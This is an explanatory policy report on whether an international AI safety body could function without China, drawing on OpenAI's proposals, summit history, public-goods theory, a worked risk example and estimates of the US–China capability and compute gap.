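# International AI safety without China, and the risk of fragmented national AI rules

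## The proposed organisation and China's place in international AI talks

An international AI safety organisation would be a standing body of states that assesses, sets standards for, tests or restricts the most capable AI systems. As of early December 2026, no such body has binding powers. Since 2023, governments have tried parts of the idea at a series of summits, through a network of national testing institutes and at the United Nations. In 2026, some of the companies that build these systems began to ask for more. Chinese developers build systems that are close to the most capable in the world, but the Chinese government takes part in only some of these efforts. The open questions are whether such an organisation can do its work without China as a member and, if each country writes its own rules instead, what those rules would leave uncovered.

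### OpenAI's plan

One request for such an organisation came from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. On 8 June 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's plan in *Built for broad benefit*. (The essay also circulated as "Built to benefit everyone: our plan", the title used in NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone*.) They wrote that there should ultimately be an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. One goal would be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety research and society's defences can keep up. The frontier is the highest general capability that AI has reached so far, and a frontier model is one at or near it.

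Altman and Pachocki's reason is that commercial and national rivalry creates incentives that are "hard to escape", which suggests that a laboratory or country that sees a danger cannot count on its rivals to slow down too. But they give the organisation only one paragraph, name no members and do not mention China. They also do not explain who would decide that a slowdown is needed, or how anyone would make a laboratory comply.

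This is one of many proposals for international AI institutions. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites a 2023 survey by Maas and Villalobos that mapped 47 of them, with functions from building scientific consensus to enforcing restrictions. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI's main American rival, had already called for an option to pause. The article describes the demand as somewhat awkward next to OpenAI's other goals. The company wants to build an automated AI researcher and believes AI systems may do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028.

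It is less odd for a company to race while asking for a collective slowdown if competition really does stop any one company from slowing down alone. But Altman weakened that explanation in September, when he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI did not think a race prevented it from slowing down, and that it had done so alone before, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models in the week before he spoke.

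By then OpenAI's request had also changed shape. On 9 September the company's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, still wanted countries to agree on when and how development "should slow or stop". Twelve days later came a more detailed proposal, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, and it was about technical standards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, lists three areas that the standards could cover:

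- how to measure progress towards AI that develops its own successors (OpenAI calls this recursive self-improvement), and how much of a company's research already runs without people
- which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review
- how to classify, track and report incidents, on a common scale of severity

The United States would lead the work. National governments would decide whether and how to put the standards into their own law. OpenAI stated that the standards would not be licences or "mandatory prerelease review". The company modelled the proposal on aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards and keep their own authority.

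This falls well short of an organisation that can slow the world's laboratories. A standard can specify when development should stop, but someone else has to enforce it. OpenAI has not dropped the larger aim, though. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI that far outstrips people, becomes relative to humans.

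### Treaties, standards and promises

What an international body could do depends on the legal form of its members' agreement. A treaty is binding under international law on the states that ratify it, and it can create an organisation with its own powers, such as a right to inspect. A voluntary commitment has no legal force, so a state or company that breaks it risks little more than its reputation. Natorski describes the commitments that states negotiate on AI as soft law, the usual term for agreed principles that are not legally binding.

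Companies also make voluntary commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, several AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. These documents set out which precautions a company will take as its models reach given levels of capability. When Adan, Guest and Araujo wrote *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* in autumn 2024, they knew of three companies that had published one (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI). OpenAI's policy agenda also lists two other voluntary commitments, signing the code of practice under the EU's AI Act and an agreement with the American government's testing institute.

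That institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. It is one of the AI safety institutes, government-backed technical bodies that test advanced models. Britain's is the AI Security Institute. The institutes typically test how much a model would help someone planning a cyberattack or a chemical or biological weapon. They mainly produce evidence and leave governments and companies to act on it.

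A standards body, by contrast, writes agreed technical requirements or test methods, usually by committee and consensus. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission run a joint committee on AI, SC 42, and OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists it among the committees the company takes part in. Compliance with a standard is voluntary until a government or a customer requires it. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were considering a self-regulatory body of their own to set safety standards, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026).

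All of these instruments work best on a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the developer can still change or withdraw it. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies. Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones, to come ever closer to today's frontier. He adds that most open models currently compete on cost, speed and user control rather than top capability.

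### Who has been in the room

China took part in the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and both China and the United States signed the resulting declaration. It balanced "enormous global opportunities" against the possibility of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" in areas such as cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, as quoted by Natorski. The declaration showed that the two countries could agree on a description of the danger, but it did not create an organisation or impose any binding duty.

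At Seoul in May 2024, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed to link their safety institutes in an international network, which first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Adan and colleagues, writing just before the San Francisco meeting, called China the most notable absentee among countries with AI development close to the frontier. They thought the United States and its allies might be reluctant to admit the Chinese government, and suggested as a compromise that individual Chinese scientists, university centres or research organisations join as associates or observers.

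Two years later the members are the same, but in December 2025 they dropped the word "safety" from their name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government announced the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first joint guidance document, which advises independent testers on choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full abilities and making results comparable. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AISI, describes the guidance.

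That work is useful, but it is far from governance. In 2024 Adan and colleagues noted that the network does not set standards, and thought of it more as a gathering of separate bodies than a single one. Even so, OpenAI's September proposal would build on these institutes, with CAISI at the centre. Neither the network's list of members nor the list of countries Constantin gives from the proposal includes China. The two lists differ slightly, since Constantin's includes Germany and India, which are not network members in their own right.

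China and the United States reversed their positions at the Paris summit in February 2025, when China signed the closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI and the United States declined to, as did Britain. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security, while the American vice president, JD Vance, warned in his speech against excessive regulation. Paris is weaker evidence about safety than Bletchley, because its statement contained much less about catastrophic risk. But it does show that an international organisation would have to plan for the absence of other countries as well as China.

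The United Nations is the one setting where membership is not in dispute. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, passed a resolution that set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel is a group of experts who assess the evidence on how AI affects people's lives. It first met in person in Madrid in April 2026 and chose 1 July for the launch of its preliminary report. The Dialogue is a recurring meeting at which governments and other interested parties exchange views. China and the United States are both included as UN members, but neither the panel nor the Dialogue has the power to test a company's model or order a slowdown.

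China has meanwhile started an organisation of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in Shanghai in July 2026.

### The American and Chinese positions in late 2026

Natorski concludes that although companies and campaigners now take part, states still decide what goes on the agenda, what gets negotiated and what gets carried out. So the positions of the two governments matter more to the proposed organisation than anything OpenAI publishes.

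President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. He cited growth and the American lead, saying "We're leading now over China by a lot," ABC News reported. The next day, Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the Security Council for international cooperation on safety standards, which Trump seemed to have ruled out.

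Trump repeated the point on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting. He opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). News agencies disagree about the adjective he used. In IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) he opposes "robust" regulation, while in Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) the word is the Turkish for "globalist". The difference matters because an objection to strict rules anywhere is broader than an objection to rules made abroad. He clearly objected to rules made abroad in his September speech. In Shenzhen he also called AI almost completely good, with "some bad elements" that need careful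 management.

China's president, Xi Jinping, has asked for roughly the opposite. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he called for shared governance rules and technical standards. In Shenzhen, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, he urged China and the United States to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes notes that the ministry's account does not describe any specific safety mechanism that the two leaders agreed on. A general call for rules commits a government to little while the other power refuses them, so Xi's statements are a weak guide to which inspections or limits China would accept.

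The US is also more willing to cooperate than its speeches suggest. CAISI hosted the network's members in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses it, promised that CAISI would keep promoting American interests and rigorous measurement in the network's talks. Washington has also been talking to Beijing directly. *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026) reports that in September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed telling each other about AI incidents that threaten national security. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) describes this outreach as tentative. The administration is therefore willing to work with allies on measuring AI and to discuss emergencies with China, but it refuses to be bound by outside rules.

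An organisation led by the United States and built from the existing safety institutes would start without China, whether or not anyone meant to exclude it, and China now has its own organisation to put its effort into. Yet Altman and Pachocki wanted *the world* to be able to slow down. A group without one of the two leading AI powers might be able to deliver that, or only some of the smaller tasks, depending on what each task requires.

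National rules could diverge even if the membership problem were solved. Trump's position makes a binding treaty unlikely for now, and the most Washington would accept is perhaps a set of standards that each government may adopt or ignore, as OpenAI proposed in September. One country could write a standard into law, another could change it, and a third could leave it out. The result could be regulatory fragmentation, in which national rules differ, conflict or leave gaps, with no common minimum. Developers could then avoid a strict rule by choosing a country that doesn't have it.

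## What the organisation would have to do, and which tasks need China

Whether an AI safety organisation could work without China depends on which of the proposed tasks it takes on, because China matters far more to some than to others. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, list eight functions that international bodies could take on. Four concern research and access to technology, such as supporting safety research and building agreement on the risks. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips.

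Later proposals combine these functions in different ways. In September 2024, senior Chinese and Western AI scientists met in Venice and called for a body that would get states to adopt a minimum set of safety measures, including a register of models and "tripwires", or warning levels that trigger action. The body could later set standards for checking that countries enforce their own rules, and countries that fell short could lose access to markets. Gardels reprints the scientists' recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

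Altman proposed his own version in the Financial Times on 1 July 2026, between OpenAI's June essay and its September proposal on standards. He wanted a US-led forum to set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and give countries and companies that follow the rules access to the technology, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He thought the forum could also help prevent unsafe racing between laboratories.

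Taken together, these plans contain six main tasks, and "working" means something different for each:

- Assessing the science works if governments accept a common account of what AI can do and how dangerous it is.
- Writing standards works if the developers of the most capable models follow them.
- Testing works if testers find a dangerous ability before the developer releases the model.
- Sharing incident reports works if a warning reaches other countries in time for them to act.
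- Checking compliance works if a breach comes to light early enough for others to respond.
- Restricting or slowing development works if nobody who could build the model in question goes ahead anyway.

### What "without China" can mean

China could participate to different degrees. A full member votes on the rules and accepts them as binding. An observer attends meetings and reads the papers but has no vote and no duties. Adan and colleagues suggested roughly this role for Chinese scientists in the network of safety institutes.

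A country can also follow the rules without joining. Ho and colleagues point out that many states that are not full members of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, adopt its standards because they think it is in their interest. If others need pressure, countries could refuse to import AI from places without certified rules, much as they close their airspace to flights from places that lack certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes restricting chips instead, so that only states whose frontier AI rules were certified by an international agency could import the most advanced ones. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands were already restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China in 2023, so for China the offer would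 amount to relief from such controls.

China and the United States could also make a separate deal. After a three-day summit in Washington, both governments announced on 26 September 2026 that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, describes China's one-page statement as light on details. Two days earlier, Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, had reported that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, record an earlier one in Geneva in May 2024, and an agreement that November to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

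A country is wholly outside if it does none of these things. China is not wholly outside today, because it belongs to the UN and has a bilateral deal with Washington.

The middle positions may become harder to hold. WAICO grew from 29 signatories to 38 in its first month, while Washington was drafting a letter telling 35 countries they could not belong to both camps, according to *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). If Washington sends that letter, it is unlikely to offer China an observer's seat.

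### Best-shot, summed-effort and weakest-link goods

Economists can use the theory of public goods to work out how much one absentee matters. A public good is available to everyone, and one user's enjoyment of it doesn't leave less for the rest. Protection from a catastrophic AI release fits this description, since no country can keep the benefit to itself. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) explores how far this framework suits AI. The group behind the paper includes researchers from Oxford, Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities.

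Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each party puts in. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set two other rules beside it. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the separate contributions and X is what society ends up with, then:

- for a summed-effort good, X = x₁ + x₂ + …
- for a weakest-link good, X is the smallest contribution, as with the links of a chain
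- for a best-shot good, X is the largest contribution, as when many people search for one prize that all of them will share

Suppose one country contributes 7 units of effort and another contributes 3. Society gets 10 units of a summed-effort good, 3 of a weakest-link good and 7 of a best-shot good. If the smaller contributor drops out, the summed-effort good falls to 7, the weakest-link good falls to 0, and the best-shot good stays at 7. A best-shot good falls only if the country with the best shot drops out. In this example, losing the larger contributor would reduce it from 7 to 3.

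Barrett's *Why cooperate?* applies the same distinction to states, with examples that Anomaly (2009) sets out in a review of the book. One country with the means can build a system to deflect an asteroid. Polio disappears only if every country eliminates it. Slowing climate change takes the combined effort of some or most countries, but it doesn't need Monaco, whose emissions are too small to matter. A country where nobody can build or run a dangerous AI model is in the same position as Monaco. Even a weakest-link task therefore needs only the parties able to cause the harm, who are far fewer than the UN's members.

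The type of good also affects how tempting it is to leave the work to others. Hirshleifer showed that parties undersupply weakest-link goods much less than goods that depend on summed effort, and undersupply best-shot goods more. Shirking on a weakest-link good also reduces the shirker's own benefit, whereas anyone can wait for someone else to provide a best-shot good. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), Harrison and Hirshleifer ran experiments in which participants moved in turn, and the results strongly confirmed the theory.

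This looks encouraging for an AI slowdown, because neither power could leave the job to the other, but it applies only if each government wants the slowdown more than the lead it would gain by cheating. A country that neglects polio vaccination saves some money but gains no strategic lead over its neighbours. For AI, Blomquist and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which states hold back on safety because they fear that a rival will put its resources into offensive AI or economic advantage instead.

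### Sorting the six tasks

Applied to the organisation's tasks, the three types give roughly this result:

| Task | Type of good | Least Chinese participation that would do |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the science | Best-shot for the analysis, summed-effort for its acceptance | None for a technical report, membership for one that speaks for governments |
| Writing standards | Best-shot to write, summed-effort to adopt | None to write, outsider that follows the rules to adopt |
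| Testing models | Summed-effort | None for members' models and released open-weight ones, consent for the rest |
| Sharing incident reports | Summed-effort, close to weakest-link in an emergency | Bilateral deal |
| Checking compliance | Same as the rule being checked | None for members, bilateral deal for limits that bind both sides |
| Restricting or slowing development | Weakest-link | Bilateral deal on the same limits |

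Several of these are arguable. One good team can write a scientific report that everyone can read, but governments may not act on a report they had no part in. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) concluded that no single process could be fast, rigorous and inclusive at once. It recommended a slow report at the UN, which governments would help to write, and a yearly report on advanced AI, led by independent scientists. Its model for the UN report was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where 195 governments approve a summary line by line and the process typically takes five to seven years.

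The UN now has its scientific panel, whose 40 experts began a three-year term on 12 February 2026 (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends giving the panel a guiding and coordinating role. Because China is a UN member, it can take part in this work whether or not it joins an American-led organisation. Without Chinese help, the faster technical report would miss some of the newest information about Chinese models, since companies hold much of that information about their own models.

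Safety assessment standards are harder to classify. Blomquist and colleagues treat developing them jointly as summed effort and compare it with regulating the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which needed both producing and consuming countries. That is the right category for adopting standards, but a few competent countries can write them.

China would need some further reason to follow a safety standard that other countries wrote, such as access to a market. The developer pays for the tests and bears the delay, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Some standards, by contrast, spread almost by themselves. The coordination of international time is one of Barrett's examples in Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007), and a country that kept its own time would mostly inconvenience itself. Ho and colleagues add that a club of like-minded countries can decide more easily but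 may find it harder to enlist others later.

Safety research is often cited as the task that least needs China. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that advances in areas such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as intended) could be best-shot goods, which one successful effort can provide for everyone. That holds only if whoever makes the advance shares it and others use it.

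Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, as Bucknall and colleagues recount. Early versions were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. AI safety methods are often harder to separate from improvements in performance. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, improved both safety and performance, so a country in the lead has a reason to keep the next such method to itself. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification methods and shared protocols better suited to cooperation. Finding a method is a best-shot task, but publishing it does nothing about a laboratory that ignores it, so getting every capable laboratory to use it is a weakest-link task.

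Testing is mostly summed effort, since each model that someone tests properly leaves one fewer untested. An organisation without China could test its members' models. It could also download and test Chinese open-weight models without needing permission, but only after their release, when it would be too late to stop it. To test an unreleased Chinese model, it would need the developer's consent, and probably the Chinese government's. Consent would be hardest to get for the most important tests, those for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because they can expose national security information.

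Incident reports are also useful when some countries don't send any, but the most important incident may go unreported. A channel between China and the United States could cover the worst cases if they agreed on what to report. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* proposes a common definition of a critical incident, which could include the theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters), a harmful autonomous cyberattack, a failure of biological safeguards or a significant loss of control. Each side would report within about 72 hours. The two countries have come closer to an arrangement on this task than on any other, and it doesn't require either to join anything.

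Whether compliance checks need China depends on the rule. An organisation can audit its own members without Chinese help, which may be enough if the rule is that they must test their models. But members may not keep to a burdensome limit on development for long if they cannot see whether China is limiting its development too. SiliconANGLE calls enforcement the open question for Altman's forum, since outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to get harder as inspections become more intrusive.

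Slowing development is the clearest weakest-link task. Barrett devotes a separate chapter to "mutual restraint", meaning agreement on what states ought not to do. The weakest-link label is open to doubt because, if Chinese developers were several years behind, the coalition (here, the states that adopt common rules without China) could slow down for a while before anyone else caught up. A smaller gap would leave less time. A coalition might also try to hold China back by denying it chips, which would not need China's consent but would need effective controls. Otherwise China has to accept the same limits, which it could do through a treaty with the United States without joining the organisation.

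### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much a coalition could gain on a weakest-link task, and how it could lose that gain. They are illustrative and do not estimate the real danger. Suppose that in any year the coalition members, taken together, have a 10% chance of releasing a catastrophic model, and that China also has a 10% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that neither releases one is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the joint risk is 19%. In general, with a for the members' chance and c for China's:

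joint risk = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − c)

| Situation | Members | China | Joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No common rules | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Coalition rules, China unchanged | 1% | 10% | 10.9% |
| China joins on the same terms | 1% | 1% | about 2% |
| Exclusion makes China less careful | 1% | 15% | about 15.9% |
| The coalition's gain is gone | 1% | about 18.2% | 19% |

The coalition cuts the joint risk substantially here, by 8.1 percentage points, without help from China. Under Hirshleifer's strict weakest-link rule it would achieve nothing, because China's caution, the lower of the two, would still set the result. With real risks of this sort, removing one of two possible sources of disaster helps even if the other remains. But the coalition could do little more, because the joint risk would still be 10% even if its members became perfectly safe.

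The remaining risk also builds up over time. If the yearly chances stayed the same for ten years and each year were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophic release would be about 88% with no common rules, 68% with the coalition alone and 18% with China in the coalition.

Exclusion could make China less careful if, for example, it cut Chinese developers off from safety research or convinced Beijing that the coalition meant to keep it behind. To cancel the coalition's whole benefit over having no rules, exclusion would have to nearly double China's risk, c, to about 18.2%, the value at which 0.99 × (1 − c) = 0.81. A smaller increase would still reduce the benefit, and in the 15% case the coalition loses more than half of its gain. China could also become more careful. If it copied the coalition's published safety methods and its risk fell to 8%, the joint risk would be 8.9%, even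 without China joining.

The assumption that the two risks are independent matters a lot, and it may not hold, because developers on both sides use similar methods and could make the same mistake at the same time. At one extreme, if China had a catastrophic release in exactly the years when the members would have had one without the coalition's rules, the rules would leave the joint risk at 10% and the coalition would gain nothing, as under Hirshleifer's strict rule. At the other, if the two never had a release in the same year, the rules would cut the joint risk from 20% to 11%.

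The example also leaves out theft. A model that is safe on a member's own servers can become dangerous if someone steals it and removes the safeguards. In September 2024, Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached the third level of a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, at which it could probably stop criminal groups or insiders. If theft raised the members' risk from 1% to 4%, the joint risk without China would rise from 10.9% to 13.6%.

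There are also more than two parties. If a third country had a 5% risk of its own, the joint risk would be about 6.9% even after China had joined, more than three times the figure in the table. Open-weight models make such third parties more likely, because a group can misuse a model without being able to train one.

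## How much of frontier AI is in China, and how China handles its risks

The equal risks in that example make sense only if Chinese developers can build models about as dangerous as the best American ones. Going by the models both sides have released, they can, but some months later. The estimated lag depends on who measures it and what they test.

### The gap in months

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one index and uses it to measure how long Chinese models take to reach a level that American models have already reached. CAISI runs its own suite of benchmarks. Britain's AISI tests only offensive cyber skills, and compares open-weight models with closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes the same comparison using a cyber version of Epoch's index. Both comparisons are also relevant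 to China because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. At the end of April 2026, the top three came from Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

| Measured by | Period | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to early 2026 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, general ability | About 8 months |
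| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports the newest test. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Moonshot released its model in October and the weights in November, a lag of four months, or five if measured to the release of the weights. Anthropic had a more capable model than Mythos 5 by then, and AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same.

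Artificial Analysis, a commercial testing firm, scores models on its own index and doesn't convert the scores into a lag in months. In April the best Chinese models scored 54, and the leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 60. In July Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 level with GPT-5.5 but behind the newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 was out by April, so Kimi K3 reached its level at least eleven weeks later.

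The estimates that are hardest to reconcile are the 8-month gap that CAISI measured in April and the 4-month gap that Epoch measured over roughly the same period. The choice of tests may explain part of the difference. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can prepare a model for a test they have seen, which would explain this. But private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often reach Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version.

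Estimates of China's lag also depend on how it is calculated. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model's score rarely matches an American one's exactly. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that an analyst can measure the lag from the American model scoring just above the Chinese one, from the one scoring just below, or by fitting smooth lines to both series. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch's range for DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from December 2025, is about six points wide, while the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 was only eight points.

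The gap between Chinese and American models also varies by ability. Kimi K3 beat every American model in a ranking of front-end code based on people's preferences, but it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in the FrontierMath benchmark. Some OpenAI and Anthropic models solve close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the newest frontier models in cyber capabilities, a week after Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead*.

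News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. The Stanford AI Index put it at 2.7% in April, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of about 3% in October. These figures do not form a trend, since the "record low" in June is more than double the April figure. They are differences in test scores, and a developer can need many months to make up a few per cent.

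Four to eight months is a reasonable summary of the American lead, but one release can change it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record on Epoch's index from 169 to 174 on 9 November. If eight points correspond to about four months, as they did in the spring, those five points added about two and a half months to the lead in a day. These measurements exclude unreleased models, so the gap between the laboratories could be larger or smaller.

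### What a few months are worth

The lag between frontier models and Chinese ones gives defenders time to prepare for a dangerous ability. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic limited access to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had a similar ability five months later. Epoch's researchers then had GLM-5.3 build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

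From that point, the American lead no longer protects against that ability, and safety depends on how many of the weaknesses people have already fixed. Five months is long enough to patch a lot of software, but probably not to prepare hospitals and vaccine makers for a new biological threat.

A continuing lead works differently, because both sides keep advancing and the leader can stay ahead indefinitely. The size of the lead depends on the speed of progress as well as the lag. If some useful measure of capability doubles every *d* months, a country that is *L* months ahead has 2^(L/d) times as much of it. A country six months ahead has twice as much if capability doubles every six months, and four times as much if it doubles every three. So while progress is speeding up, the same lag can give the leader a growing military or economic advantage.

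Members of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China wrote in November that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). By Barry's measurement, they were still about six months behind. The weak part of the old assumption was that this lag was safe, since six months was never much protection.

### Computing power and chips

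China trails the United States by far more in computing power than in capability. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* instead counts chips by owner, and puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than that of any one of the biggest American cloud companies.

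The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips, which could change it a good deal. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit) into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about a third of the computing power in China. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which American export controls generally allowed when Epoch published the estimate in April 2026.

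China cannot easily make up the shortfall at home. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is fast and scarce. Epoch expects Nvidia to have about 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which gives Nvidia about 99 times as much computing power in total. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

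China's computing power depends heavily on what the US government lets Nvidia sell there. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Bloomberg's analysts credit more efficient methods for keeping Chinese developers within a few months of American ones. The House committees attribute much of the progress to extraction, in which a developer collects another company's model outputs on a large scale and trains its own model on them. They wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers doing this through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. Both explanations could be true, but they have different consequences for a slowdown. A developer that depends on copying American models would lose some of its speed if the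 Americans stopped, while one with better methods would catch up.

### Chinese models in other countries

Chinese models are already in use inside the countries that would form a coalition. The two House committees published their joint report on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation under their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. They examined three American companies: Airbnb, the delivery firm DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

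Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Its assistant handles roughly 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, according to the committees' figures in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Chinese models appeal to companies mostly because of their price. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

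Nobody has a reliable count of all this use. The committees called it widespread but hard to track, because a company can download a model, alter it, rename it and build it into another product. They chose their three cases as illustrations, and they were arguing for restrictions. Stanford researchers who were not making that case reached a similar conclusion about the world as a whole. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports that they found at least a dozen Chinese institutions producing state-of-the-art models, which have apparently overtaken American ones in global distribution.

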